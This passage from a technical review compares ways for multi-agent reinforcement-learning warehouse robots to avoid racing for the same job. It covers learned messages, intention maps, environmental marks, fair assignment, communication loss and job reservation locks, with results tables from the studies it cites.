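where $h_{j'}$ is the memory of agent *j′*, $g_{j'}$ is 1 if that agent speaks and 0 if it stays silent, *J* is the number of agents and *C* is a learned matrix.

Nobody assigns a meaning to the 128 numbers. Because they are continuous, training can adjust the sender's network according to how the message affected the receiver. The gate makes a yes-or-no choice, so the algorithm treats speaking as an action and makes it more likely when it leads to more reward. Averaging is a drawback when a robot's teammates claim two different jobs, because the robot receives a blend of both claims.

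The main test was a hunt for a single prey that stays in one place. Each predator lost 0.05 per step until it reached the prey, and from then on it earned

$$0.05\,n^{\lambda}$$

per step, where *n* is the number of predators at the prey. The exponent λ is 1 in the cooperative version, 0 in the mixed one and −1 in the competitive one. With three predators at the prey, each earns 0.15, 0.05 or about 0.017. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of |λ|, which would make the mixed reward 0, but the text gives it as 0.05.)

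Cooperative predator agents learned to communicate almost all the time. Competitive ones rarely communicated, and they stopped once they had reached the prey, when each new arrival would have reduced their reward. Warehouse robots that are rewarded individually might likewise learn not to report a shelf they have found. They would have less reason to hide that they have claimed a shelf, because announcing the claim can keep rivals away.

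The table gives the average number of steps per episode in the mixed version. Episodes on the largest grid end after 80 steps.

| Messages | Reward used in training | 5×5 grid, 3 predators | 10×10 grid, 5 predators | 20×20 grid, 10 predators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Individual | 16.5 | 28.1 | 75.0 |
| Gated (IC3Net) | Individual | 8.9 | 13.0 | 52.4 |
| Always sent | Individual | – | – | 50.2 |
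| None | Team average | 16.4 | 28.0 | 77.4 |
| Always sent (CommNet) | Team average | 9.1 | 13.1 | 76.5 |

Messages roughly halved the search time on the two smaller grids. On the largest, they helped only the agents that trained on their own rewards. The gate brought no gain there, since agents that always sent messages did about as well.

All the predators should go to the same prey, so these results show that messages speed up a search, but not that they prevent duplicate trips. Messages can even draw agents together. In a related task, ten units in the game *StarCraft* had to find one enemy. With the team-average reward, they succeeded in 18.0% of episodes without messages and 9.2% with CommNet. Singh and colleagues observed that the CommNet agents gathered in one place first, then explored from there as a group. IC3Net reached 64.2%, though its results varied widely between runs.

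*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that also learns when to transmit, over a simulated wireless channel. In a predator-prey test, its agents ended up transmitting about 65% of the time and did about as well as agents that always transmitted. When the researchers reduced the bandwidth, these agents sent fewer messages and performed as well as before, while an older method, TarMAC, got worse. This is good evidence that agents can learn to save bandwidth, but again all the agents were looking for the prey.

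### Maps of intended paths

In *Spatial Intention Maps for Multi-Agent Mobile Manipulation* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2021), robots share something much closer to a claim. Whenever a robot picks a destination, it broadcasts the corner points of its intended path. A teammate about to choose a destination draws these paths onto its own map of the floor. Each line has a value of 1 at the sender's current position and fades along the path, so it is fainter in places the sender will take longer to reach.

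Robots choose at different times, while the others are already moving, so a robot normally has its teammates' latest plans before it commits. This avoids most ties. The robots learned by Q-learning, and robots of the same type shared one network. Each robot received a reward of 1 for an object it delivered and a penalty of 1 for hitting another robot.

The table gives the average number of objects that four lifting robots collected within a fixed time. The small room held 10 objects and the large ones held 20.

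| Room | Intended paths on a map | Destinations as plain coordinates | No shared intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, empty | 9.54 | 8.38 | 7.92 |
| Large, with doors | 19.57 | 14.07 | 13.96 |
| Large, with tunnels | 19.00 | 12.43 | 11.89 |

The plain coordinates also give each robot's destination, but they hardly helped in the rooms with doors or tunnels. A message therefore has to be in a form the receiver's network can learn to use, in this case an image aligned with its map.

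Much of the gain in these rooms probably came from smoother traffic. A separate rescue task is more relevant to racing, because a robot only had to touch an object to rescue it. Maps raised the number of objects rescued from 18.49 to 19.52 out of 20. Without them, several robots often went for the same object, especially when few were left. Some of those cases would not count as racing because no other work was available. Wu and colleagues show the overlap in plots of the robots' paths but don't count how often it happened.

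Among possible destinations, the trained network generally gave lower values to objects that another robot already intended to rescue. The two-zone game suggests that this worked with private rewards because every object was worth the same, so a robot had little to gain by chasing one that a teammate was about to reach.

Robots could do almost as well without messages if they tracked where their teammates had recently been and used a second network to predict what those teammates intended to do. The trained policies also ran on four real robots, which collected all 10 objects in just under two minutes on average. That test did not include a comparison without maps.

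A newer system, *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), lets agents revise their intended moves over several rounds of messages before they act. The researchers left the trained policies unchanged and altered only the messages that neighbours received. In one test, agents kept sending their first intention instead of their current one. In another, the researchers shuffled the messages among senders. The tests showed that the agents depended on up-to-date intentions. These agents were finding paths, not choosing jobs, but the same tests would show whether warehouse robots use each other's claims on jobs.

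### Marks left in the environment

Robots can also communicate by leaving marks for others to find. Aina and Ha used a virtual map for this in their tunnel experiment. When a robot moves into a cell, it records that the cell is occupied, whether it is carrying a pellet and what it is doing. The strength ρ of the occupancy mark changes by

$$\rho(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,\rho(t)+\beta$$

where α is the rate of decay and β is the amount a robot adds. If α is 0.1 and nobody returns to the cell, the mark falls to about half its strength in seven steps. Nearby robots receive the marks as part of their observation.

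Besides using marks, the full method trained the robots one after another and shared their rewards, so marks alone can't explain why it made so many more trips than separate Q-networks. When only marks were added to the shared reward, they improved results for teams of three and four but helped teams of five much less.

These marks mostly record where a robot has been, which helps avoid jams. They would not have stopped the race in the opening example, because each robot's marks would have been behind it. To prevent that race, a robot would have to mark the shelf itself before driving there. Aina and Ha suggest radio tags or projected codes as physical marks, but the experiment was a simulation that assumed robots read every mark accurately.

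### Neighbour messages and a fair assignment

*DISPATCH* (Liu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) combines local messages with a rule for dividing up the tasks. Each agent shares its observations with neighbours in range, which can relay the information further. There are as many tasks as agents, and agents differ in how well they can do each task.

During training, a central program gives each agent one task. It chooses the one-to-one assignment that maximises

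$$\sum_j w_j\log u_j$$

where $w_j$ is the importance of task *j* and $u_j$ is how well its agent can serve it, after a discount for distance. The logarithm makes the rule fair to tasks. Suppose one assignment serves two equally important tasks with values of 9 and 1, and another serves both with 4. The first has the larger sum, but the rule picks the second because 4 × 4 is more than 9 × 1.

The agents then earn more during training for approaching their assigned tasks and lose reward for heading to another agent's task. The method therefore uses both reward and communication to discourage racing. After training, the agents no longer use the central program and have only their observations and messages.

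With seven agents, replacing the assignment reward with one based on each task's nearest agent raised completion time from 2.75 to 3.62 and distance travelled from 10.50 to 12.08. Both versions kept the messages, so the comparison shows the effect of the assignment rule but does not show how much communication helped. Liu and colleagues also tested their approach in a simulated warehouse, but a central supervisor assigned the jobs there.

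### Lost messages and limited range

A robot that hears nothing can't tell whether a job is free or a claim has gone missing. Suppose that in the two-zone game with a shared reward, one robot chooses first, always takes A and announces it. The other goes to B if the message arrives and to A if it doesn't. If a share *q* of messages is lost, the team averages

$$14(1-q)+10q=14-4q$$

At 50% loss this is 12, still better than 11.14. Above about 71% loss, the robots would do better to ignore messages and choose at random in the best proportion.

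*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) measures how lost messages affect six hand-designed methods, none of which involves learning. Four simulated robots had to visit ten known targets. In one test, the robots stayed still and exchanged messages until they had a stable plan that included each target exactly once. The table shows how many of 100 attempts produced a stable plan for each of the five methods that plan several visits ahead.

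| How robots divide the targets | No loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot runs the same calculation (DMCHBA) | 100 | 100 |
| Robots predict each other's plans and correct them with claims (HIPC) | 100 | 100 |
| Robots bid for sets of targets (ACBBA) | 98 | 9 |
| Robots compare how much travel each target adds (PI) | 70 | 3 |
| Robots exchange complete team plans (DGA) | 100 | 4 |

The first method did well because every robot started with the same information, so the robots could reach the same answer without exchanging messages. Once they were moving, they had to learn which targets their teammates had already visited, and that information could get lost. Lott and Honary counted each arrival at a target that another robot had already completed as a duplicate visit. With settings meant to keep the longest route short, DMCHBA averaged 1.71 duplicate visits per mission across all the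 lossy conditions, while DGA and HIPC each averaged about 1.35.

DGA therefore had among the fewest duplicate visits despite failing almost every planning test at 50% loss. Robots that keep replanning don't need to agree on a complete plan before they set off. The wasted visits also had a limited effect on travel, with DGA's longest route growing from 21.9 steps to 24.4 at 40% loss. However, messages that prevented physical collisions always got through. The usual delay was also 0.04 seconds, while a move took 1.6 seconds, so the study provides little evidence about slow networks.

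Limited communication range can completely hide one robot's claim to a task from another. *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (2026) models robots that set out from several hubs. Robots at unconnected hubs can't observe each other's choices, and a robot finds out that a task is already done only when it gets there. Robots can't change tasks on the way, so receiving another robot's claim after leaving the hub doesn't help.

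A robot could guess what a missing message said. Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, trained a network with memory to estimate missing messages from earlier ones, using the true messages as the target during training. They report that their full system completed more tasks under communication loss. However, each robot already had its own goal. Positions are fairly predictable from one step to the next, but a new claim on a job may not be.

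The same system reduces communication by dividing the robots into groups. If 100 robots all send their information to each other, they need 9,900 transfers per step. With five groups, they need at most 400 transfers between groups. *Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse* avoids these exchanges by having one network choose the robots' moves in sequence, so that each choice accounts for the earlier ones. This would stop two robots from choosing the same job, but it requires collecting all the robots' observations in one place, and the paper tests it on routes to given goals.

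Messages can also mislead. A robot with private rewards might claim several shelves in advance to keep rivals away, even if it can reach only one of them soon. Robots that share a reward have no such motive, but an old claim from a broken-down robot would also keep others away. Shared information can also mislead a whole team, a problem that *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) calls "malignant epistemic herding". It compared three ways for agents to share their beliefs during a search. All three beat no communication, but the method with the quickest successes worked in only 38.8% of episodes, compared with 63.9% for another.

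### Fewer conflicts or only better results

Few of these experiments counted how often robots went for the same job. Most measured something that would improve if racing fell but could improve for other reasons too.

| What the agents use | What researchers measured | Did they count conflicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Gated messages | Steps to reach a single prey | No |
| Maps of intended paths | Objects collected | No, but plots show overlapping paths |
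| Marks in a tunnel | Successful trips | No |
| Neighbour messages and fair assignment | Time, distance and fairness | No |
| Hand-designed claims, bids and plans | Duplicate visits and travel | Yes, but every version had messages |
| Random ranking, sent at every step | Success in choosing different actions | Yes, in the two-action XOR game |
| Separate estimates, no messages | Collisions over tasks and reward | Yes |

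The last row comes from *Acting on the Unseen* (2026), in which only one robot could serve each task. Robots that learned independently with a standard method collided in about 97% of their attempts and earned less than robots that chose at random. With the paper's own method, each robot built a different estimate of what the tasks were worth to it, and they collided in about 12% of attempts. In the most crowded setting, giving each robot a fixed random offset that it never shared roughly doubled the reward. A test of communication should therefore include robots that differ from each other but do not communicate, since differences alone can prevent many conflicts.

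### Locking a job

A simple alternative is a shared list on which a robot reserves a job before it sets off. The system then refuses that job to every other robot. In the two-zone game, a robot would earn 0 by going to A after the other had reserved it, so it goes to B for 4 even with purely private rewards. The team earns 14. If each robot is equally likely to reserve A first, each averages 7 instead of the 5 it would expect from racing.

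A lock works where the message "I am taking A" failed because it changes the reward the second robot can get. The robots still race to reserve a shelf, but losing that race wastes a fraction of a second rather than a trip. However, if the second robot in the opening example reserved the near shelf first, the closer robot would have to go to the far one. The system can reduce this problem by collecting requests for a moment and then choosing the nearest robot.

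Cardei and colleagues' simulator, STAT, has a lock of this kind. The lock limits the loss from a conflict to one step for each losing agent, but it does not train the agents to avoid conflicts.

*Fixed-Haven Reservation for Online Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Dense Warehouses* (Hirayama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) tests a much stricter reservation system called SHARP. A central planner pairs a free robot with a nearby job, then checks that the robot has a collision-free route to the pickup, the delivery point and its own home cell. If it does, the planner reserves the whole route and removes the job from the pool. The planner never transfers the job to another robot, even if a closer one becomes free.

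Two of the comparison methods, both based on the PIBT algorithm, left a job open until a robot reached it, so several robots could head for the same pickup and those that arrived late had to choose again. These methods and SHARP still finished every run on the map with the most room to manoeuvre, but SHARP was the only method to do so on a map with branching dead ends.

That advantage seems to come from the safe routes home rather than the lock on jobs. Token Passing, in which robots choose jobs in turn, finished none of its runs with 30 robots on the branching map. It finished all of them when Hirayama and colleagues made its robots check the full route and return home after each job. Nobody counted the trips that PIBT robots lost to each other.

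SHARP's planning takes a lot of computation, most of it for routes. With 30 robots and the highest rate of new jobs, it made about 4,200 route searches per run on the roomy map and 57,000 on the branching one. A lock on jobs alone needs only a list that every robot can reach and a time limit on claims, so that a broken robot doesn't block a shelf forever.

### When learned messages are worth having

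When the jobs are on a list, each job needs one robot and the network is reliable, the first choice should be a lock, which lets only one robot claim each job. Identifying one of 100 jobs takes 7 bits, sent once per job. An IC3Net agent that communicates sends 128 numbers at every step, or about 4,100 bits at 32-bit precision, and may still not learn to send a clear claim. No study seems to have compared learned messages with a lock on the same transport jobs while counting duplicate trips.

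Robots that run the same assignment calculation can keep dividing the work even if the network often fails, as long as they agree on where everyone is and which jobs are open. Learned messages are more useful when robots have no list of jobs and must find them first, because the robots need to share what they discover and the designer may not know in advance which details will matter.

Shared intentions can also help robots that have already reserved different jobs, because two of them may still meet in a doorway, which a lock on the shelves does not prevent. The intention maps brought their largest gains for lifting robots in rooms with doors and tunnels, where a robot needed to know its teammates' routes as well as their destinations.
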